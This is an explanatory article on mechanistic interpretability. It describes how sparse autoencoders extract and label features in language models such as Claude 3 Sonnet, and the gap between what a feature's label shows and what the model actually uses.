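# Interpretable features for people, places and security vulnerabilities in language models: what they show about how a model reaches its answers

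## How a feature is extracted from a language model and given a name

In language model research, a feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept a person can name. Researchers have found features for the physicist Richard Feynman, Rwanda, the Golden Gate Bridge and computer code with security holes. Features form during the model's training, and researchers find them by training a second network on the model's internal activity. A person, or more often another language model, then names each feature after reading the text on which it is active. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes, hope that features will show how a model arrives at its answers. An active feature might show this, or it might show only that the model represented something in its input without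 using it. Telling which is the case takes some knowledge of how researchers find features and what evidence supports their names.

### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Both parts read the vector at a position and add their output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the resulting vector into a probability for every possible next token.

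Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, a view that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, it is the sum of the earlier layers' outputs, so whatever an early layer computes about a name in the prompt can reach later layers. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that some layers pass information to later ones by writing it into a small part of the residual stream that the later layers read.

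The neurons are the hidden units of the MLPs. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function and produces one number, its activation. A neuron can sometimes be interpreted by finding which text makes it respond, but usually that text has no common theme. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

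According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its vectors, and the concept's strength is how far the vector extends in that direction. When several concepts are present, their vectors add. A neuron is only one of infinitely many directions, so a concept's direction need not match any neuron's. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model also represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. A space of D dimensions has room for only D directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but when D is in the thousands, it has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, a concept that is present also produces a weak signal along the directions of other concepts. This interference is small if most concepts are absent most of the time.

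In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that ordinary training can lead a network to store more properties than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny network to compress five input properties of differing importance into two numbers and then recover all five. When the properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When the properties were rare, it stored more of them, although they interfered with each other. The extension to real language models remains a hypothesis, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

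Bricken and colleagues tried to build a model whose neurons each respond to one thing, but gave up. They explain the failure with a small calculation. In their example, four equally likely contexts each call for a different next token, and a single neuron is either on or off. If the neuron switches on for only one context, the network gets that one right and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it switches on for two contexts, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7, even though the neuron no longer identifies a single context. Bricken and colleagues turned instead to a tool that separates a finished model's activity into cleaner parts.

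### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) extracts features from a language model. It is a small network that rewrites the model's internal vector as a sum of a few features from a large set. This section describes the version that *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic.

Let x be the residual stream at one token, a vector of D numbers, and let F be the number of features, usually far larger than D. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes an activation for each feature i:

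fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a vector of D learned weights, the dot product eᵢ · x measures how well x matches it, and cᵢ is a learned constant, the bias. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so a feature whose match is too weak is simply off. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from the features that are on:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector x̂ is the reconstruction, b is another learned bias, and dᵢ is the direction of feature i. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make the following loss small, on average over a great many tokens:

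loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation, and λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise the SAE could lower it by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match, without making the activations any sparser. Neither term measures what a feature means or what the model does next with x.

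As an invented example, suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions and the SAE has three features, one for a place, one for a person and one for insecure code. Their directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), are 120 degrees apart. Each encoder vector equals the matching direction, and the biases are zero. At a token that names the place, the residual stream vector is x = (2, 0). Its dot products with the three encoder vectors are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the activations are 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0), which equals x.

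But the same vector has other exact decompositions. The three directions sum to zero, so activations of 3, 1 and 1 also give (2, 0), and so do 4, 2 and 2. All three solutions have zero reconstruction error, but their sparsity penalties differ. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first solution, 0.5 for the second and 0.8 for the third. Sparsity matters so much to the method because recovering many activations from few numbers has no unique answer unless most of the activations are zero.

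Now let a token involve both the place and the person at strength 2, so that x = (1, 1.73). The dot products are 1, 1 and −2. The SAE activates the right two features but at only half their proper strength, because the two directions partly cancel, and the squared error is 1. With thousands of dimensions, the directions can be much closer to perpendicular, which makes this error far smaller. The penalty also pushes activations below their correct values. In the first case, lowering the place activation from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so training moves the activation toward the lower value. Templeton and colleagues list this effect, called shrinkage, among the method's weaknesses. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest activations at each token, setting the rest to zero. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe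 this Top-K design as a common choice in recent work.

### From Claude 3 Sonnet to the open feature sets

Bricken and colleagues had worked on a model with a single layer and 512 neurons. It was unclear whether the method would work on a model people actually used until Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected abstract concepts to be most common. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's vectors. The remaining variance, up to 35%, is an error term that no feature describes.

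Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it stayed at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens. By that test, about 2% of the features in the smallest SAE were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with roughly 12 million live features. Even these did not cover everything the model could talk about. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Concepts that occurred more often were more likely to have a feature. The researchers estimated that an SAE would need something like a billion live features to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Anthropic judged that finding a full set of features with the techniques of the time would take far more computation than training the model had. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.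 Several broader features can also jointly pick out a concept that has no feature of its own.

A larger SAE can also divide a concept among more features. The single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE corresponds to two features in the mid-sized one and eleven narrower ones in the largest.

Sonnet's weights are private, and most work since has moved to models that anyone can download. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, provides Top-K SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with K set to 50 or 100 and between 32,000 and 128,000 features per layer. Almost none of these features are dead, partly because of an extra training term that the Sonnet study did not use. Neuronpedia,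 an open-source website, hosts both sets along with others for Llama, gpt-oss, Olmo 3 and Gemma 4 models, and lets visitors search more than 50 million features and similar vectors. It also has newer tools that do not depend on a fixed list of features, such as natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into text.

Some of these sets contain transcoders as well as SAEs. An SAE rebuilds the vector it is given. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that a per-layer transcoder takes an MLP's input and reproduces the MLP's output, so its features stand in for a step of the computation. A cross-layer transcoder takes the same input and also predicts that input's contribution to the outputs of all later MLPs. Public transcoders now exist for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses four collections of them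 but disputes how far their features differ from plain neurons.

### Writing the label

A feature comes out of training with an index number but no name. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Sonnet, for example, is number 31,164,353 in the largest SAE. To name a feature, researchers run the model over a large body of text and collect the passages where the feature's activation is highest. For this feature, the top passages are all about the bridge. A person can read twenty passages and write a label, but not for millions of features, so a language model usually does this instead.

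*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to explain each feature from its 40 strongest examples, each with 32 tokens of context around the active token. It then scored each explanation on 100 further examples, half of which activated the feature. Labelling and scoring 540 features cost about $50, of which $45 went on scoring. At the same price per feature, labelling and scoring the 12 million live features of the largest Sonnet SAE would cost about $1.1 million.

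To score a label, a model reads it with some new text, without seeing the activations, and predicts where the feature is active. If the label is good, the predictions match the actual activations. The choice of examples affects the label, since one written from the strongest passages alone describes only the top of the feature's range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore combines up to ten top examples with five from each quarter of the feature's nonzero activations. It has two language models write labels and test each other's, partly on passages where the feature is inactive but a similar one is active.

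All of this describes what activates a feature. A feature may be better described by what it makes the model write next, and *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced a labelling method that also considers the output tokens a feature promotes. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses no example passages at labelling time. Meng, Guo and colleagues object that the usual labels record what a set of passages has in common, which may differ from what the feature represents. Their method adds a feature's direction to the internal activity of a language model trained to put such directions into words. The new labels agreed with the existing ones on up to 56% of a strictly filtered random sample with a 27-billion-parameter model, but on at most about 17% with a 1-billion-parameter model. Both the existing labels and the training data came from top passages, so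 even perfect agreement would not answer the objection.

### Searching with prompts

Researchers can browse features by label or, if they already have a concept in mind, start from a prompt and see which features it activates. Templeton and colleagues ran the words "The Golden Gate Bridge" through Sonnet and listed the features most active on the token "Bridge". The top five all had descriptions that reasonably fit the word. The most active was the Golden Gate Bridge feature, followed by features for the word "bridge" in several languages, words in phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

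The strongest features on a prompt often relate to punctuation or grammar. To help remove these, researchers write several prompts that contain the concept and several similar ones that lack it, then keep the features that are active on all of the first group and none of the second. *Qwen-Scope* describes a graded version that ranks features by the difference in their average activation between the two groups. For insecure code, Templeton and colleagues trained a linear classifier on feature activations to find which features separated secure from vulnerable programs in a small dataset. They found the unsafe-code feature they went on to study this way.

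The result depends on which examples are contrasted. If the vulnerable programs in such a set also happened to be older or shorter than the others, or were more often written in C, a feature for any of those properties would pass the filter too.

### Steering and ablation

Prompts and top passages show when a feature is active. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could respond reliably to something and still have no function in the model. To look for effects, researchers change the residual stream and let the remaining layers run on the altered vector. Steering adds some amount of the feature's direction:

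x′ = x + α dᵢ

The number α sets the strength of steering, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. In the Sonnet study, the researchers steered by clamping, which fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value v. This is the same formula with α = v − fᵢ(x). They clamped the feature at every token position and left the SAE's error term unchanged. They gave v as a multiple of the highest activation they had seen for that feature, so "10×" means ten times that maximum.

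Ablation sets the feature to zero at a position where it was active:

x′ = x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The researcher then compares the model's prediction with and without the change. Ablation has no effect where fᵢ(x) is already zero, but steering can activate a feature in text where it would otherwise be off. Ablation is also slow because every active feature at every position needs a separate run of the model, so researchers often first use attribution, a fast linear estimate of ablation's effect, to choose which features to ablate.

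## What it means to call something a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge

Calling feature 31,164,353 of the largest Sonnet SAE a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge can mean several things. It can mean that the text concerns the bridge whenever the feature is active (specificity), or that the feature is active whenever the text concerns the bridge (sensitivity). A reader may also take it to imply that the SAE has a feature for every landmark the model represents, or that this feature is the model's one basic unit for the bridge. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

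Specificity and sensitivity are the easiest to confuse. As conditional probabilities, they are:

specificity = P(concept present | feature active)

sensitivity = P(feature active | concept present)

Suppose a feature is active on one in ten mentions of the bridge and on nothing else. Its specificity, which machine learning researchers usually call precision, is 1, and its sensitivity, which they usually call recall, is 0.1. Every passage that activates the feature is about the bridge, so a person who reads only those passages cannot notice the nine in ten mentions that don't activate it.

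### Specificity

A simple count can measure the specificity of some features, such as one for Arabic script, because a program can tell whether a character is Arabic. No such rule can determine whether a passage is about a bridge, so Templeton and colleagues used a language model as the judge. They drew about 1,000 activations of the bridge feature from the SAE's training text and asked Claude 3 Opus to rate each one from 0 to 3. A 3 meant that the label cleanly identified the text where the feature activated, a 2 that it was loosely related to that text or fitted something nearby, a 1 that the connection was vague or distant, and a 0 that the label was irrelevant to the whole passage.

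The text that activated the feature most strongly essentially always referred to the bridge. At weaker activations the ratings fell, and the text was more often about other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues chose this feature and three others for their straightforward meanings, so the result does not show how specific a typical feature is.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated the exercise on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. As a counterpart to the bridge feature, they picked one labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". They wrote a few sentences for each of the four rating levels, from quantum physics at level 0 to a man sipping a cappuccino at level 3, and the feature's activation rose with each level. But another feature in the same model, labelled "references to coffee",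 was also active on "coffin" because it responded to the letters "coff". In ordinary text "coff" nearly always belongs to "coffee", which is probably why the label looked right. A feature labelled as being about Morocco also responded to "mor" in other words.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is unlikely to respond only to a particular string of letters, because it is also active on photographs of the bridge. It responds to them even though the sparse autoencoder (SAE) was trained only on text.

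A label can also pass a test because the test leaves out the cases the label gets wrong. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but on only about 0.01% of tokens. If the researcher draws the test passages at random, probably none of them will mention either. The judge then sees only passages where the feature is inactive, and a label that names Socrates alone does as well as one that names both.

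### What the weak activations mean

The bridge feature gets its name from the passages that activate it most strongly, but most of its activations are weak. Critics objected that a median passage where the feature is active is irrelevant to the bridge by the study's own rating scale.

The worry is older than SAEs. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in BERT, an early language model. The sentences that activated it most strongly seemed to be about the meanings of song titles. But among 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, those that activated it most had nothing to do with song titles. SAE features have a milder version of this problem. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature whose strongest activations concern nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones seem to concern international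 conflict in general. Another feature's strongest activations concern the Space Shuttle, but some of its weaker ones have no connection with spacecraft.

Templeton and colleagues offered several explanations for the bridge feature's weak activations. A feature's strength might represent how confident the model is that a concept is present. The feature might respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ones, such as other San Francisco landmarks. The SAE might have separated the concepts badly, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows only when the feature is weakly active.

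Interference could also activate the bridge feature. Suppose the direction for Alcatraz has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the feature's encoder vector, which has length 1. If the model represents Alcatraz at strength 10 while reading a passage, the match is 10 × 0.3 = 3. Adding a bias of −1 gives the bridge feature a value of 2, even though the passage doesn't mention the bridge and the model may not have represented it.

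Templeton and colleagues were not very concerned about weak activations that don't fit a feature's label. They expected very weak activations to mean little, since rounding them down to zero can improve specificity without adding much to the reconstruction error. They also noted that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. On this view, counting activations is misleading because it gives weak and strong ones equal weight. Suppose that 900 of a feature's 1,000 activations have strength 0.5 and occur on text unrelated to the bridge, while the other 100 have strength 10 and occur on text that mentions it. The 10% of activations that fit the label make up 69% of the total activation.

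The objection and the reply are both correct, but about different quantities, and which one matters depends on what the later layers do with small values. Even if the reconstruction error is small, a later layer could add a weak bridge activation to several other weak signals and act on the sum. Some evidence also suggests that the weaker values carry information. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) took the 80 most active SAE features for each of four parts of speech in the model Gemma 2 2B and found that about 18% were shared by all four. But when a feature responded to several concepts, it often took a different range of values for each. An intermediate value could therefore be a consistent response to something other than the labelled concept.

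The features that contribute most to a model's vectors do not necessarily have the best labels. Zhang and Wang measured each feature's share of the total activation on an input, across hundreds of SAEs. The features with the largest average share were less interpretable than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. This is not evidence against the bridge feature's own strong activations, but a list of the strongest features on a prompt may be dominated by features whose labels deserve less trust.

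### Sensitivity

Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure than specificity. Measuring it requires a fair sample of texts about the bridge, which is hard for a person or a language model to write without favouring the obvious cases. A feature may also represent something narrower than its label. It will then miss texts that fit the label, and the researcher cannot tell whether the feature is insensitive or the label is too broad.

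As a basic check, the researchers took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of all the features in every case, which is good evidence that it is not tied to English. But an encyclopedia's opening sentence names and defines the bridge, so this is about the easiest case. The check did not test passing mentions, nicknames or descriptions that never give the name. A feature can miss less obvious cases like these. The Llama coffee feature, for example, did well on "coffee" and "espresso", including in German and Japanese, but missed "portafilter", "ristretto" and "crema".

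Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a way to test thousands of features without labels. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activated it, most of them from the top of its activation range. They had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new passages like these and counted how many activated the feature. When they added an automatically written label to the prompt, the new passages activated the feature less often. Based on the samples they inspected, they believe such labels are sometimes too general.

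In an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had a label score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Most of these were active on more than half of the new passages, but 82 (6%) were active on at most half, and 23 (just under 2%) on at most a fifth. So a feature can have an excellent label score and still be inactive on most of what it appears to stand for.

To check whether the new passages resembled the old ones, Tian and colleagues had people compare them without knowing which were which. Of 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their feature, the raters judged 79% indistinguishable from the passages that did. The figure for genuine activating passages was 83%.

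Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million, and it declined in all seven SAE designs they tested. Sonnet's bridge feature comes from an SAE more than thirty times larger still, and nobody has run this test on it. The averages may also be too high. The study excluded features that were active fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens, and those that often stopped activating when the passage was cut to about twenty tokens. At a million features, these two filters removed 79% of the sample. A feature for a single bridge could easily be rare enough to be excluded.

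### Completeness and the London boroughs

Sonnet can name tens of streets in many London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found no feature for about 40% of the boroughs. To search for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt that named it and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote a label for each feature, and a person judged whether any label singled out the concept. The standard was fairly strict. For Richard Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, while "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just pass. The result therefore depends partly on how the labels were worded, and a borough feature that ranked sixth on the prompt would count as missing.

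The researchers then investigated what determines whether a concept has a feature. They took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurred in a stand-in for the training data. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest SAE, with about 12 million live features, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens.

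Sonnet may represent rare concepts less distinctly, which would explain this pattern, or the SAE may produce it. The study could not separate these explanations, because the SAEs and the model were trained on very similar data. Artificial data can help separate them, because the researcher decides which features it contains. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best, a Top-K design, recovered 43%. They recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features, although the reconstructions explained 71% of the variance. Since the data contained all 3,200 features, the SAEs alone were responsible for the missing ones.

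A combination of broader features can also represent something that has no feature of its own. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, an SAE can represent New York City with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. A borough could be represented in the same way, or information about it could be in the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

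### Splitting and absorption

A feature in one SAE sometimes corresponds to several narrower features in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. Sonnet's San Francisco feature splits this way, so "the San Francisco feature" is ambiguous unless you say which SAE it comes from. Larger SAEs also add concepts. The two larger SAEs, for example, have a group of earthquake features near San Francisco that the smallest lacks.

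Splitting is fairly harmless if the narrower features together cover everything the old one did. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a related effect that is harder to notice, which they call feature absorption. One feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B seems to mean "starts with S". It is active on most words that begin with S but not on "short". Instead, a different feature responds to "short" in its various spellings, and its direction includes a component of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. When the researchers first removed the S component from the feature's direction, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. So the model had the information that "short" starts with S, but the SAE had put it into the "short" feature.

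The sparsity penalty favours a San Francisco feature that stays off when the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge. As an invented example, suppose a model represents San Francisco by a direction p and the bridge by a direction c, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other, and every text about the bridge also involves the city. On a bridge token, the model's vector is p + c. An SAE with one feature for each direction activates both at strength 1, with a penalty of 2λ. If the bridge feature instead has the direction p + c, it reconstructs the vector exactly by itself, and because this direction has length √2, the penalty falls to 1.41λ. This requires the San Francisco feature to be off on bridge tokens, which an encoder vector of p − c achieves, since (p − c) · (p + c) = 0. The feature still activates normally on other texts about the city.

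Chanin and colleagues produced the same effect in a small experiment with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. They then found absorption in all of the several hundred language model SAEs they tested, with more of it in larger and sparser ones. An inactive San Francisco feature therefore does not show that the model failed to represent the city.

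*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) disputes part of this account. It found 7,067 absorbing features in 31 SAEs, none of which represented a narrower concept contained in the broad one. One such feature, which responds to "st", activates in place of a "starts with S" feature on some words, but only 56% of the tokens that activate it start with S. On this reading, the two features overlap, and the SAE uses the more specific one where they do. The measured rate of absorption also depends on which concept a person expected the broad feature to represent. On either account, the broad feature fails to activate on some words that start with S, so the label "starts with S" would still mislead a user.

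### Whether the bridge feature is a basic unit

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a model's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that this set of features would have to be unique and complete, and that each feature would have to be atomic, meaning that it could not be broken down further.

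Researchers tested completeness by adding single features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already had a similar feature and now represented the same thing twice. Others improved it, so they carried information the smaller SAE had missed. For example, a feature for the phrase "make sure" had no counterpart in an SAE half the size.

Leask and colleagues tested whether features were atomic by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts including science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Sparsity may again explain this. An SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with only six features, but each coloured shape then activates two of them. With nine features, one for each combination, a blue square activates only one. A large SAE may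 therefore have a "blue square" feature even if the model handles colour and shape separately. Similarly, a bridge feature might be a compound of "bridge", "San Francisco" and "famous landmark". Nobody has decomposed Sonnet's bridge feature like this, and Leask and colleagues studied only two small models and did not use very large SAEs.

Training the same SAE twice also gives different features, even when only the random starting values change. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with 131,000 features for one MLP of Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features across runs. They concluded that a set of features is a useful way to divide up a model's activity rather than a list of what the model uses.

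Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they propose that models do have atomic features and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector instead of continuing it. About 70% of the feature directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. The theory also predicts that a broad feature lost to splitting will return once the SAE is large enough, which sometimes happened. For example, a feature for words that start with "a" got worse as the SAEs grew and then recovered. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many features per text as the largest ones, so overly strict sparsity may cause much of the splitting.

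These findings conflict less than they seem to. A set of 4,096 features covers mostly common concepts, which should be stable according to the theory. Paulo and Belrose measured instability in a set 32 times larger. A single bridge is a rare concept by comparison, and Templeton and colleagues trained only one SAE of each size, so we don't know whether a second run with 34 million features would produce the same bridge feature.

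### Features from models that have learned nothing

A high label score does not by itself show that an SAE has found something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model then labeled a sample of the features and scored the labels. In many settings, especially for the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. When the researchers instead gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell to roughly chance, so the scoring method does not give high scores to every set of features.

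A network with random weights still gives the same word a similar vector each time, so an SAE can learn features from it, though simple ones. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but in the random models most features stayed tied to one token or a few.

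Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. They fixed part of the SAE at random values, or kept it close to those values, and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did equally well on a test of editing the model's facts.

Neither result shows that the bridge feature is an artefact. A random network could easily yield a feature for the token "Bridge", but it has not learned to connect the bridge's English name, its Greek name and a photograph of it. The checks on other languages and images are therefore better evidence that Sonnet learned this concept than any label score.

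### What the label may be taken to assert

If the Golden Gate Bridge feature is strongly active, the text or image very probably refers to the bridge. If it is weakly active, the subject may be another landmark or something unrelated. If it is inactive, we can conclude little about whether the text or image refers to the bridge, and even less about whether the model has information about the bridge.

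Researchers often want the label to mean more than this. Ronge and colleagues use a definition under which part of a model represents a concept only if it is active on instances of the concept and if changing it changes the role the concept plays in the model's predictions. Top passages cannot establish the first condition, which is sensitivity, and a label written from them contains no information about the effects that the second condition requires. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) notes that such a label may name an "activation regime" rather than a "causal axis". Templeton and colleagues did test for effects, and when they clamped the bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. This evidence is separate from the label, which would have been the same without the experiment.

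## The difference between a feature that is active and a feature that is used

Neither a feature's label nor a clamping experiment tells us whether the feature mattered to the answer the model gave on a particular prompt. Five claims are worth separating here, and each says more than the last about how a model reached its answer:

1. The feature is active. Its activation is above zero at some token of the input.
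2. The information is decodable. An outside classifier can tell from the model's internal activity whether the labelled property is present, on inputs that were not in the classifier's training data.
3. The feature can influence output when changed. Steering it, on some input and at some strength, changes what the model writes.
4. The feature is used on this input. Its natural activation, the one it has when nobody interferes, makes a difference to the model's output on this prompt.
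5. The path from input to output is traced. Researchers know which parts of the input produced the activation and which later steps carried its effect to the output.

### How one claim can hold without the next

Suppose an SAE has a feature labelled "bridges" that is equally active on every token of every text. It would be active on a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge, but its activation wouldn't help distinguish passages about bridges from other passages. The weak activations of Sonnet's bridge feature have the same problem to a lesser degree.

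Information that a classifier can read from a model's activations may have no effect on the model's output. Suppose a model's residual stream has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and its later layers compute the score of the next token as 3x₁. If x₂ is 1 when the text is about San Francisco and 0 otherwise, a classifier can use x₂ to identify text about the city without error. But steering with a feature whose direction is (0, 1) changes only x₂, so it has no effect on the score.

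Changing a feature can also affect a model's output even when the feature has no effect on the prompt at hand. Suppose a later layer adds ReLU(f − 5) to the score of some token, where f is the activation of a San Francisco feature. Clamping f at 12 raises the score by 7. If the natural activation is 2, the layer adds nothing, so removing the feature changes nothing. Likewise, Templeton and colleagues clamped Sonnet's bridge feature in contexts where it was inactive, so it had contributed nothing to Sonnet's ordinary answers there. They also found that interesting results usually required values outside the feature's observed range, which is one reason people object to steering.

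Suppose that removing a California feature makes the answer "Sacramento" less likely. The feature may have promoted that word directly, or it may have helped a later layer find the word "capital" in the prompt. Ablation measures only the total effect, so researchers need other tools to separate the two routes, such as attribution graphs, which map the influences among features on a single prompt.

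The five claims do not form a strict logical chain. Information can be decodable even if the SAE has no feature for it, as may be true of the missing London boroughs.

### What probes could not show

The difference between information that can be decoded from a model and information the model uses came up before the current work on SAEs, in a dispute about probes. Probes are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activity to predict a property such as a word's part of speech. They had predicted many grammatical properties with high accuracy, and a growing number of studies took this as evidence of what the models relied on.

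One worry was that a probe might simply learn the property from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for this by giving every distinct word one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random. The word kept its tag wherever it appeared. A random tag has nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get it right only by recognising the word and memorising the tag. They then defined:

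selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On vectors from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones. The difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer predicted 97.3% of the real tags but also 92.8% of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. A probe that can memorise arbitrary tags this well provides little evidence about ELMo. Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

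Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy, and *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) applies them to probes for geography. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses them on probes that predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled labels.

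Control tasks rest on the assumption that the probe alone is responsible for any success on random tags. But the model's vectors contribute too, because a vector that identifies the word makes its tag easier to look up. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompts learned random tags with 74.5% accuracy, about 20 points below its score on real tags. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, the gap between those two scores, but a test against models with random weights gave the opposite ranking.

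*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that a model's vectors cannot contain more information about a property than the sentence they are computed from, and that under a mild assumption they contain exactly as much. We therefore learn little about the model from finding that the information is present in its vectors. A successful linear probe also shows that the information is easy to extract.

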